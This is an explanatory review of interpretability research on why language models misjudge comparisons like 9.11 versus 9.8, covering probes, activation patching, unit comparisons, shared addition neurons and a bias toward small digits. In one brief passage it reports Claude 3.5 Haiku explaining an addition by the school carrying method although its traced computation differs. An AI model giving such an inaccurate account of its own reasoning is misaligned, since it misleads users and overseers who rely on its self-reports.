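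Another problem is that Sandoval copied activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter prompt. The "Q:" at the start of the failing prompt shifts every later word, so the same position holds different words in the two prompts. If "Q" and ":" are separate tokens, the activations from the "8" of 9.8 in the simple prompt land on the "9" of 9.8 in the failing prompt. This makes it hard to interpret a repair as a transfer of the correct comparison. Copying from a prompt of the same length, such as one with two neutral tokens in place of "Q:", would avoid the problem.

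The repair has little practical use, whatever the copied activations contain. It requires a successful run of the same question in another format, and anyone who has that run already has the right answer. The experiment also doesn't support the paper's suggestion that models could handle numerical tasks with only eight heads and save 75% of the attention computation, because Sandoval copied eight heads into a model in which all the others were still working.

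### Testing the wording by itself

Testing whether the format changes the answer doesn't require accepting this mechanism. Transluce's 320 pairs, in both orders and in Sandoval's three formats, would make 1,920 questions, each needing only one run at temperature zero. The test should also control for a bias towards the shorter decimal, for example by including 9.8 and 9.85 or asking for the smaller number.

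If the effect holds up, the next step is to find out which part of the format matters. The simple and question-and-answer prompts differ in the opening "Q:", the line break and the final "A:" or "Answer:". Researchers could change these one at a time, for example by removing "Q:" but keeping "A:" on a new line.

This would also help test whether associations with Bible verses and dates explain the error. In Llama, attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so two prompts that differ only in their endings have identical activations at "8" and "11", including those of any verse neurons. If changing "Answer:" to "A:" were enough to reverse the answer, the difference would have to arise in how the model uses those activations at later tokens, not from stronger associations at the numbers. But if the opening "Q:" made the difference, it could have changed the activations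 at the numbers, and researchers could measure whether the verse and date neurons became more active there.

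## Comparing numbers across notations and units

If rewording the question can reverse Llama's answer, the model may already represent the correct comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 internally when it writes the wrong number. No published study appears to have measured this for 9.11, but two studies from 2026 examined the internals of models during other comparisons that small models often get wrong. One study used numbers in different notations, and the other used quantities in different units.

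### Comparing 5.7 × 10² with 580

In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner asked models to compare a number in scientific notation with an ordinary one, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The answer is 580, since 5.7 × 10² is 570. On 1,600 test questions, seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters got between 50% and 70% right, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 94%.

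The mixed notation made these questions hard, since a footnote reports 100% accuracy when both numbers were in the same notation. If that figure includes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of the seven models, the same-notation pairs can't have included many like 9.8 and 9.11, because that model got only 55% of Transluce's comparisons right. *1,729 vs. 1729* (2026) reports that accuracy on other numerical tasks also dropped substantially when the same problems used uncommon scripts or number formats, and that worked examples or an explicit key to the numerals recovered much of the loss.

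Yuchi and colleagues then trained probes to find out what the models represented internally. A magnitude probe reads the activation vector h at the last token of a number x and estimates its size:

w·h + b ≈ log₂ x

Training chooses the weights w and the constant b. The single direction defined by w was enough to recover a number's approximate size, although Levy and Geva found separate representations of each digit. In Mistral 7B, the median error was about 2.3% on the test questions, but 19% on numbers in real scientific papers.

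For 570, an error of 2.3% amounts to 13, which is more than the gap between 570 and 580. Comparing two such estimates worked no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. The probe's accuracy also depended on the notation in its training data. A probe trained on both notations accounted for over 99.8% of the variation in log size. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals accounted for 56% of the variation in scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation accounted for 34% in decimals. The model may therefore represent size somewhat differently in the two notations, even though a probe can find a direction that works for both.

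A separate comparison probe reads the vector at the end of the question and classifies which of the two numbers is larger. It did far better than the models' own answers:

| Model | Model's answer correct | Comparison probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% |
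| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |

The gap is large, but the two columns come from different tests. The probe was trained on 8,000 labelled questions, while the model was given one worked example. The probe's input activations also came from a prompt without that example, so the table doesn't show that the right comparison was present in the model's activations when it answered wrongly.

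### Answers that follow position

Llama 2 and Mistral almost always answered with the second number, whatever the values were. That number is larger about half the time, so both models scored about 50%.

The preferred position seems to come from the worked example. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the example, Llama 2 began naming the first number every time. Mistral and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B changed in the same direction but less completely, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Yuchi and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 copied the position of the example's right answer. The paper is inconsistent about that position, describing the answer as second but printing a prompt in which it comes first. In either case, Llama 2's choice depended on the order of the numbers in the example, not on the numbers it had to compare.

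In at least two of the seven models, the numerical signal was overridden by position, which is unrelated to dates or verses. But position doesn't fully explain the errors. With five examples that alternated the position of the right answer, the position bias disappeared in Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, but the small models still performed near chance on numbers within about 7% of each other, such as 570 and 580.

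The order of the options could also affect how Llama 3.1 compares 9.8 and 9.11. If the evidence for the two answers roughly cancels out, a mild preference for the first or second option would decide the answer, and accuracy over both orders would be near 50%, close to Transluce's baseline of 55%. This preference would not reduce accuracy on 9.3 and 9.8 if the numerical evidence there is strong. Transluce could test this by reporting accuracy separately for each order. A large difference would mean that position decides many of the answers, and that some of the gain from switching off verse neurons may have come from a change in the position preference.

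### Training the model on the comparison signal

Yuchi and colleagues also tried to improve the answers by training the models on 8,000 cross-notation questions. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for writing the right number. In a second version, they added the error of a comparison probe placed 90% of the way through the layers:

total loss = text loss + 0.02 × probe loss

Reducing the probe loss pushes the model to represent more clearly which number is larger.

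| Training | Average of seven models | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.33% | 55.06% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.61% | 96.44% |
| Fine-tuning with the probe loss | 94.83% | 95.81% |

Almost all of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. The probe loss added an average of 3.22 percentage points beyond that, which the paper's abstract wrongly describes as a gain over the base models. About half of this average came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which gained 11 points. Llama 3.1 answered about ten fewer questions correctly out of 1,600 with the probe loss.

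The extra gain is still useful, because it amounts to 38% fewer errors than remained after ordinary fine-tuning. But it is weak evidence that the models already had an internal comparison that they were failing to use. The training changed the internal signal and the written answer together, so it may have built a new connection between them or improved the comparison itself. The test questions also had the same wording as the training questions, and nobody appears to have checked whether a model trained this way also gets better at comparing 9.8 and 9.11.

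### How a probe can succeed without the model comparing

A comparison probe can be right even if the model never compares the numbers. Suppose the vector at the end of the question contains log a along one direction, p, and log b along another, q, at right angles to it. If p and q have length 1, a probe with weights p − q computes

(p − q)·h = log a − log b,

which is positive exactly when a is larger. The model has only stored the two sizes, and the probe does the subtraction.

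One result suggests that the models did more than this. In four of the seven, the comparison probe did much better on close pairs than comparing the two magnitude estimates did. Yuchi and colleagues infer that these models were probably comparing the numbers. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because the magnitude estimates come from different tokens, where information about size may be noisier than at the end of the prompt.

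Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested this problem more directly in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, using three-digit sums and the small model Gemma 2 2B. They chose 800 sums so that the model got about half of them wrong, then trained probes to read the first digit of the correct total. The best probes were right more than 90% of the time, so even if all their errors were on sums that the model got wrong, they were right on at least about 80% of those sums.

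Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes were doing the addition themselves by training probes on an early layer. These probes could decode each digit of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but only probes on much later layers could decode the total. If a probe could add the digits itself, it should have succeeded on the early layer too. The researchers tentatively conclude that the model holds partial, noisy information about the correct total and that the probe refines it. They also used the probes to flag steps in written solutions for a second attempt, which corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps without making any correct steps wrong. Most errors may therefore remain uncorrected even when a probe detects them well.

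*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on another task. On questions that a model got wrong, a probe on the last layer found the right answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

These probe results don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that a probe may detect something merely correlated with the property of interest, and that later layers may not use the property even if it is present. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this on a probe that distinguishes true from false statements in a Gemma 2 model. Removing features that mattered for both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed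 1%.

A probe can also miss information that a model uses. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that changed the answer when copied between images, even though probes could recover little about the count from them. A failed probe on 9.8 and 9.11 would therefore not prove that Llama lacks the right comparison. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they never altered the representations while a model was answering, which would show whether the model uses them.

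### A comparison that a model does use

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on simpler numbers in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the larger of a pair of two-digit whole numbers, which it does correctly for all 8,010 possible ordered pairs.

They traced the comparison through three layers. At layer 13, the model represents each number's size along a single direction. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where the two add together. Neurons in layer 14 then compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine these local results into one signal that indicates which position holds the larger number.

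Hindupur and colleagues changed the model's answer by changing this signal. They copied the activation along the layer 13 direction from a question about 99 and 61 into a question about 12 and 61, and the model then gave 12 as the larger number. The copied activation indicated that the first number was large, so the model chose the first number, but it still read the digits from the prompt. Such interventions produced the predicted answer in 94% of 400 new tests. The researchers claim only that this signal is enough to control the answer. Without it, the model might still compare the numbers in another way.

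This is much stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy, and it suggests one way a model could wrongly judge 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. The same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote in the reply discussed earlier that 9.11 is larger because 11 is greater than 8. If an earlier step passes 8 and 11 to this mechanism instead of 0.8 and 0.11, the mechanism will correctly pick 11 as the larger number, and the answer will be wrong. This part of the model would then contain no suppressed correct comparison to recover. However, the study used only whole numbers, so it is unknown whether the same neurons respond to the digits after a decimal point.

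### When the number and the unit disagree

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked which of two lengths or masses is larger, such as 110 cm or 1.2 m. The right answer depends on the sum of two differences, which they call the quantity margin:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r is the number, s is the size of its unit in metres, and the logarithms are to base 10. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numbers contribute log(110/1.2) ≈ +1.96, which favours 110 cm. The units contribute log(0.01/1) = −2, which favours 1.2 m. The margin is about −0.04, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

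The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All did well when the margin was large and worse as it approached zero. The pattern also appeared when the researchers asked for the smaller quantity, a control that Transluce's test lacked.

Sasaki and colleagues propose that the models rely on rough cues, mainly which number is larger and which unit is larger. As an invented example, suppose a length gets 3 points for having the larger number and 3.5 for having the larger unit. Between 110 m and 1.2 cm, 110 m has both and scores 6.5 to 0. Between 110 cm and 1.2 m, the cues conflict, and the model correctly chooses 1.2 m by 0.5 points. The scores are the same for 130 cm and 1.2 m, so the model again chooses 1.2 m, even though 130 cm is longer.

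To test this proposal, they measured each model's preference as the average log probability of the first answer's tokens minus the average for the second answer's tokens. They fitted formulas to predict this preference. The table shows how much of the variation in preference each formula accounted for in Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close pairs, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

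| What the formula uses | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both lengths in a common unit | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Exact number difference and exact unit difference | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Only which number is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

The last row fits the idea of rough cues, but the comparison with the true margin is not quite fair. A straight line fitted to all pairs predicts almost no preference when the margin is near zero, even for a model that always chooses correctly and confidently. The cues in the last row switch between two values, so they can predict a strong preference for close pairs. The sign of the true margin also switches between two values and would be a fairer comparison, but the paper's 34 formulas don't include it. The drop in accuracy near zero isn't conclusive evidence for rough cues either, since a model that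 converted both lengths to metres with a little noise would also make most of its errors there.

### Changing the number and unit signals

Sasaki and colleagues then used a trained method called distributed alignment search to find two separate parts of the activation vector, one for the number difference and one for the unit difference. They replaced each part with its counterpart from a different question and checked whether the model's answer changed as the two new differences implied.

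For example, the number difference might come from "300 m or 2 m" (+2.18) and the unit difference from "5 mm or 7 cm" (−1). Their sum is +1.18, so the model should now choose the first quantity, whatever the original question was. Half of the interventions should have changed the answer, so chance was 50%.

In Qwen3-4B-Base, the success rate on 1,000 new interventions was about 88% at layer 8 and between 92% and 96% at layer 20, depending on the training run. The effect was strongest at the last token of the second unit, where the model has all the information it needs. Interventions based on the two lengths in a common unit also beat chance, but did worse at every layer tested.

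These results are good evidence that number and unit differences affect the answer as partly separate signals, but weaker evidence that the model combines them crudely. The predicted answer in each intervention came from the exact sum of the two differences, which is the correct rule, and the model's answers matched these predictions more than 90% of the time in later layers. Adding the differences is also mathematically equivalent to converting both lengths to metres and comparing them. Sasaki and colleagues say their methods don't identify a unique mechanism, and they found that a probe could read the true margin from the model's activations.

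The unit also differs from a Bible verse in being relevant to the question. A model that ignored units would call 5 cm longer than 2 m. The study therefore shows how a model combines two cues that it needs, and sometimes weighs them badly, rather than how an irrelevant association interferes with a comparison. Switching off the unit signal wouldn't fix the model's errors, whereas a model comparing decimals should lose nothing if it stops treating them as verses.

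Writing out the unit conversion helps. In one published example, the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking rewrites 4.597 cm as 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm, so it only has to compare the numbers. Rewriting 9.8 as 9.80 helps in a similar way.

### Could the right answer lose at the output?

Llama could correctly represent that 9.8 is larger than 9.11 and still answer wrongly, if another order that ranks 9.11 above 9.8 pushes d, the score of "8" minus the score of "11", below zero. A probe could still read the decimal order perfectly, because its training lets it pick out one direction in the model's activations and ignore the rest. The model's output weights are fixed, so they add up everything that affects the two scores, including the other order.

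Yuchi and colleagues make this possibility more plausible, since they found a readable comparison in models whose answers were close to chance. But their questions were difficult for a different reason, and in Llama 2 position was the signal that prevailed. Sasaki and colleagues show that two signals can push an answer in opposite directions, but every number in their test had three digits after the decimal point. In that format, 9.8 and 9.11 become 9.800 and 9.110, which removes the difference in length that seems to cause the error.

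Researchers could test the idea on Llama 3.1 with two probes, one trained to identify the larger decimal and the other to identify which number has the larger value after the point when those digits are read as a whole number. The training data would need to include pairs such as 7.6 and 7.13, where the two orders conflict, and pairs such as 7.6 and 7.85, where they agree. Otherwise a probe could succeed by learning to choose the shorter decimal. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) used a similar pair of probes to separate what models represent about a maths problem's solvability from what they say about it.

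Both probes might well succeed, because the digits contain enough information for either order, so the important step would be to remove each direction from the activations and measure d. If the correct comparison is present but outweighed, removing the decimal direction should lower d further, and removing the whole-number direction should raise it, perhaps above zero. If removing the decimal direction doesn't change d, the probe has found information that Llama doesn't use for its answer. Repeating the measurement with the verse neurons switched off would show whether they contribute to the whole-number signal, weaken the decimal one, or affect d in some other way.

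## Neurons shared between arithmetic, dates and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild*, from May 2026, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses largely the same few neurons to add plain numbers, count months and work out clock times. Switching off neurons because their descriptions mention dates or verses therefore risks disabling ones the model also needs for numbers.

### Counting months by ordinary addition

The researchers asked the base version of Llama, which has had no instruction tuning, questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They also asked it about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and had it add two numbers up to 100.

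*Arithmetic in the Wild* finds that Llama 3.1 adds six months by first computing an ordinary sum, such as 14, and only then converting it to a month. Language models tend to represent the months in a circle, so Llama might instead have moved six steps around it. The finding supports most of what *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) suggested about the earlier Llama 2, which was that it might turn the month into a number, add modulo 12 and turn the result back into a month. The exception is that Llama 3.1 doesn't do the addition itself modulo 12.

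Llama answered every question correctly when the count stayed within the year, but only 55% when it ran past December. This also suggests that Llama doesn't count months around a circle, where passing December would be no harder than passing June.

The stronger evidence comes from copying activations between tasks. The researchers used distributed alignment search, the method that Sasaki and colleagues used on units, to find the part of the activation vector that carries the answer at the last token, after the feed-forward part of layer 18. Copying it from "six months after August" into a plain sum tended to make the model write 14, and copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February.

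Copying from months to sums gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Copying from sums to months worked about as often as the model normally answers month questions correctly. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, but they produced different numbers when copied into a sum, so Llama had not yet converted them to months.

Llama gets "twenty months after October" wrong. But copying the activations from questions like this one into an addition problem made the model write the correct total (here 30) 63% of the time. In many of these errors, then, the model added correctly but failed to convert the total to a month. This is better evidence of a correct intermediate result than a probe could give, because the copied activations changed what the model wrote.

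### How 28 neurons encode a sum

To find the neurons that do the adding, the researchers measured how much of each layer 18 neuron's output goes into the part of the vector that carries the answer:

ω = (length of the neuron's output vector within that part) / (its full length)

A neuron with ω = 1 writes only to that part, and one with ω = 0 doesn't write to it. For addition, 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons had ω above 0.4. The same search, run separately for the other tasks, found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these except one hours neuron were among the 28. If the sets for months and addition were unrelated, they would share 0.03 neurons on average.

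The researchers chose the threshold of 0.4 by eye, so the exact number 28 has no special meaning. They also think the threshold leaves out some neurons needed for large sums.

Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Neurons with the same period T together encode the sum's remainder after division by T as a point on a circle, like the one Levy and Geva used for single digits but with T in place of 10.

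Neuron 8887, which has a period of 5, shows how one neuron can combine two inputs. As described earlier, a Llama neuron's activation is SiLU(u) × v. On questions about hours, u responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and v responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The activation is therefore large when six hours are added to 15:00, and the total of 21 also leaves a remainder of 1. Other neurons respond to other combinations, and the sum of all these neurons' output vectors points towards the right remainder.

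For "six months after August", Llama brings together the 6 and August's number, 8, at the last token by layer 18. The neurons there encode the remainders of their sum, 14. The table shows how these remainders narrow down the answer when the sum can be anything from 2 to 24.

| Period | Remainder of 14 | Angle on the circle | Totals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° | All even numbers |
| 5 | 4 | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
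| 10 | 4 | 144° | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 14 | 252° | 14 |

Later layers turn 14 into February, the second month, but the researchers did not study how.

The other periods can still help alongside the period of 20. The numbers 14 and 15 are only 18 degrees apart on that circle, so a little noise could confuse them, but they are at opposite points on the circle with a period of 2. When the researchers switched off just the two neurons with a period of 2, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, which for this question would be January and March.

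The researchers also changed the remainders directly, using probes trained only on plain sums. For example, setting the total to 6 in "four months after March" should change the answer from July to June. This worked on average for questions about months, hours and weekdays, but results for individual questions were noisy, and the researchers had to amplify the signal to ten times its usual size.

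### Switching off the addition neurons

The table shows Llama's accuracy with the 28 neurons set to zero, and with all the other neurons in layer 18 set to zero instead. The rows for months, hours and weekdays cover counts of up to one full cycle.

| Task | All neurons active | 28 neurons off | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
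| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |

The fourth column is a much stricter control than switching off a few random neurons. Removing more than 14,000 other neurons from layer 18 did far less damage than removing these 28, so the damage from removing the 28 can't be a general effect of disturbing the layer.

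Llama still answered half of the questions about hours correctly without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must contribute. The result also depends somewhat on wording. In a question about when a flight leaves, accuracy fell from only 39% to 23% without the neurons. Weekdays are the least understood case, because the model seems to number them in an unusual way that the researchers could not fully explain.

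That October, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, repeated the ablation on addition and got almost the same result, a fall from 94.3% to 23.6%. They then tried it with features from a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They applied the same threshold of 0.4 to three transcoders for layer 18, and one gave 87 addition features.

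| Removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 63 features that closely match a single neuron | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |

Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 63 neuron-like features perform the computation and that the other 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. Their results don't quite fit this conclusion, because removing the 63 lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points and removing the 24 barely changes it, but removing both groups lowers it by 64 points. Perhaps the 24 can partly make up for the loss of the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski also attribute the fall to 30.6% to removing the neuron-like features in one place and to removing all 87 in another.

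Shabalin and Piotrowski found that most of the addition features were near copies of the neurons, so these features might not separate a neuron's different roles. Removing them would probably disturb the model's handling of months and hours too, but Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only addition.

### Addition in citations and tables

A month question explicitly requires addition, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that addition features also activate in texts that never mention a sum. The researchers, at Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which trace how features affect each other and the output. They built the graphs on a more interpretable substitute for the model, then tested some of the conclusions on the model itself.

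For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the total at about 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 and favours a total ending in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the 1. Qwen2.5-7B's written reason for choosing 9.11 may be no more reliable.

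The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in several other kinds of text:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation began at minute 6. Earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so this one should end at about minute 45.
- In a table of business costs, each month's figure rises by about $8,970. The feature was active where $26,880 is followed by $35,820. (The exact sum would be $35,850, so the table itself contains a small error.)
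- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the next item is the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the feature's role in the citation by suppressing it, which changed the model's prediction of the year. When they replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This shows that the feature helps calculate the year. The evidence from the two tables is weaker, because the researchers describe the feature's likely role there but report no such intervention.

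These examples were also chosen from cases where the method worked. The researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they do not explain how the model recognizes that a citation or a table requires addition.

### What a date label can hide

Someone who had seen the feature for 6 and 9 only in bibliographies might reasonably label it "journal citations". The label would fit those texts but not describe what the feature does. A user who relied on it and removed the feature to stop citations from interfering with arithmetic would remove part of the mechanism for adding 36 and 59.

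The same could happen with neurons labelled as responding to dates. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons in another model, Gemma 3 4B, respond to more varied text at lower activations, and Monitor's descriptions may miss those weaker responses. If one of the 16 month neurons in layer 18 is most active on calendars, its description might mention only months, even if Llama also uses it to add plain numbers.

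Models also reuse neurons across sums written in symbols, computer code and word problems. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that keeping only about 100 to 500 of these shared neurons active per layer, in the feed-forward parts of the later layers, preserved nearly all of the performance on addition and subtraction. Removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance, while removing equally many random ones had little effect. The attention parts and the earlier layers stayed intact, so the shared neurons weren't doing the arithmetic on their own.

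For Transluce's repair, the risk is plausible but unmeasured. Its search for "Bible verses" selected 500 neurons from the whole model, and there appears to be no published comparison of that list with the 28 addition neurons. Such a comparison would be easy, because the descriptions and the neurons' numbers are public. A random choice of 500 would almost never include any of the 28, so even two or three would suggest that the repair removes part of Llama's arithmetic. (Transluce used the instruction-tuned version of the model, so researchers would first have to confirm that the same neurons do the adding there.)

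If some of the neurons are shared, Llama could get better at comparing 9.8 with 9.11 while getting worse at adding them. The gain from 55% to 76% doesn't rule this out, because none of the 1,280 questions requires a sum.

### A route for the wrong context

Sharing could also cause errors. A component that gives a correct result in one context can lead to a confident wrong answer when another context activates it by mistake. The clearest example comes from GPT-2 small, the early model from the ablation study discussed above.

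*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied how the model completes sentences about an event that lasted from, say, 1732 to "the year 17…". A sensible completion is any two-digit number above 32. Attention heads bring the starting year to the end of the sentence, and feed-forward layers then make larger numbers more likely. The model reuses most of this mechanism for price ranges. When the researchers disabled every connection outside the mechanism, the model kept 88.9% of its performance on prices.

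GPT-2 also reuses the mechanism in cases where it leads to wrong answers. If the sentence gives the year in which something ended and asks when it started, the answer should be smaller, but GPT-2 still predicts a larger number. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. The researchers traced both errors to the same components that produce the right answers elsewhere.

This directly demonstrates harmful reuse in a comparison, but the dates are the subject of these sentences, not an irrelevant association. The model applies "later means larger" to a date that requires the opposite, whereas the Bible-verse explanation requires the model to read plain numbers as verses. GPT-2 is also far smaller and older than Llama 3.1, and the researchers describe their tests of other prompts as mainly qualitative.

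Lindsey and colleagues found a shared component in Claude 3.5 Haiku that favours a wrong answer without causing an error. Given (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 favour writing 9 by default. Other features detect that a multiplication follows, and the model uses the 9 as an intermediate step and answers 27. If those other features were too weak, the model might stop at 9, though the researchers don't report such a failure.

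In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) found evidence that numbers about one thing can shift a model's answer about another. They showed four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, example questions and answers about some places or people, then asked for figures such as the population of a different place or the birth year of a different person. The models' answers moved towards the average of the example answers, even after the researchers controlled for the true value. The effect grew with the number of examples and was larger in the smaller models.

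A probe at the question mark detected a related shift inside the models before they had written an answer. The models' representations of different quantities also overlapped. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the year people started work predicted their birth year better than a probe trained on birth years did. This fits the idea of a shared representation of size that unrelated numbers can disturb. But the evidence is correlational, since people born later also start work later, and the researchers did not change the shared representation to see whether the answers would change too.

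None of these studies tests how models compare decimals. Takagi and colleagues mention the 9.11 error only as motivation. The 28 neurons in Llama add numbers, whereas choosing between 9.8 and 9.11 requires comparing them. The researchers tested those neurons only on calculations, so it remains unknown whether a date such as September 11 activates them when there is nothing to add.

Neurons used both to compare numbers and to put dates or verses in order would be more relevant to the 9.11 error. Hindupur and colleagues have located neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that compare two-digit whole numbers. Switching these off while the model decides whether September 8 or September 11 comes later would show whether it needs them for dates too. If it does, reading 9.8 and 9.11 as dates could cause the model to compare 8 and 11 using those neurons.

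## Arithmetic errors from common digits, familiar formulas and irrelevant details

A comparison question already contains both candidate answers, but in a calculation the model has to produce the digits itself, so a general tendency to write 1 more often than 9 could cause errors. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) looked for this tendency in six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and traced it to neurons in the later layers of some of them.

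### Benford's law and the digits in training text

Populations, prices, measurements and many other real-world numbers start with a small digit far more often than a large one. The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed in 1881 that in books of logarithms the pages for numbers starting with 1 were the most worn. Frank Benford, a physicist, confirmed the pattern in more than 20 sets of data in 1938. Benford's law gives the share of numbers whose first digit is d:

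P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

For d = 1 this is log₁₀ 2, or 30.1%, and for d = 9 it is only 4.6%. Steady growth explains the difference. For example, a town of 10,000 people has to double before its population starts with a 2, but a town of 90,000 needs to grow by only 11% to reach 100,000. A town growing at a steady rate therefore spends much more time with a population that starts with 1 than with 9.

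The law applies to first digits. Under the same distribution, the second digit is a 1 in 11.4% of numbers and the third in 10.1%. About 17% of the digits in three-digit numbers that follow the law are therefore ones, compared with 10% if every digit were equally common.

Shao and colleagues compared the law with the digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a 22.4-terabyte collection of training text from the Allen Institute. They report a close match but show it only in a chart, without percentages. Training text is also skewed toward certain kinds of numbers. According to Ni, round numbers, common dates and small whole numbers dominate, while long numbers and numbers in scientific notation are rare.

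### Too many ones in the answers

A model may write 1 often because many correct answers contain a 1. To rule this out, Shao and colleagues built a benchmark whose correct answers use the digits 0 to 9 equally often. It has seven kinds of problem, with over 1,000 questions in each. According to the conference abstract of *Benford's Curse*, the digits are balanced within each kind, so 1 should make up 10% of the digits in each kind's correct answers.

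All six models wrote too many small digits. In the four kinds of multi-step problem, the digit 1 made up between 11% and 22% of the digits in the answers of the four models for which the paper gives figures. The researchers also recorded the first wrong digit in each of Mistral 7B's incorrect answers. These digits were skewed even more toward small digits, and their distribution was close to Benford's law.

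The result for wrong answers is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers balanced only the correct answers. Multiplying or dividing numbers from a wide range gives results that roughly follow Benford's law. A model that made a slip early in a problem and then calculated perfectly would therefore tend to end up with too many ones, even if it had no preference for the digit. (This objection is an inference from the design of the benchmark.)

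A simpler task avoids most of this problem. Shao and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to double the last number in a list, which it first had to identify. The model wrongly named 1.81 as the last number in a list ending in 1.81 and 8.26, but correctly named 1.05 in a list ending in 8.51 and 1.05. Across many lists, it was noticeably more accurate when the last number began with 1 or 2 than when it began with 8 or 9. The model doesn't need to calculate anything before naming the number, so an earlier arithmetic error can't explain the difference.

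### Neurons that point towards a digit

To find where the preference arises, Shao and colleagues used the logit lens, which Sandoval also used to read a model's likely next token at earlier layers. On problems where the model was unsure, large digits gained probability gradually, while small digits gained most of theirs in the last few layers. In those layers, the whole model's digit preferences also followed the feed-forward output much more closely than the attention output.

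They then scored how strongly each neuron favours a digit. A neuron's output vector raises some tokens and lowers others, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The score for digit i is

score = (sum of the ranks of all ten digits) / (rank of digit i).

If a neuron ranks "1" 20th and the ranks of the ten digits add up to 10,000, its score for 1 is 10,000 divided by 20, or 500. A neuron that ranks all ten digits about equally scores about 10 for each.

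The neurons most selective for 1 scored higher than those most selective for 7 in all four models compared this way. The scores, summed over the neurons, correlated at 0.949 with the frequency of each digit in the training text. This result is not decisive, because there are only ten digits and almost any preference for smaller ones would have produced a high correlation. Even a straight line falling from 1 to 9 correlates at 0.86 with Benford's percentages.

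The score also doesn't account for how strongly a neuron activates. Doubling a neuron's activation doubles its effect on the answer but leaves the ranking of the tokens, and so the score, unchanged. A barely active neuron whose output direction closely matches "1" can therefore outrank one that does far more to make the model write a 1. Attribution, which Transluce used, doesn't have this weakness.

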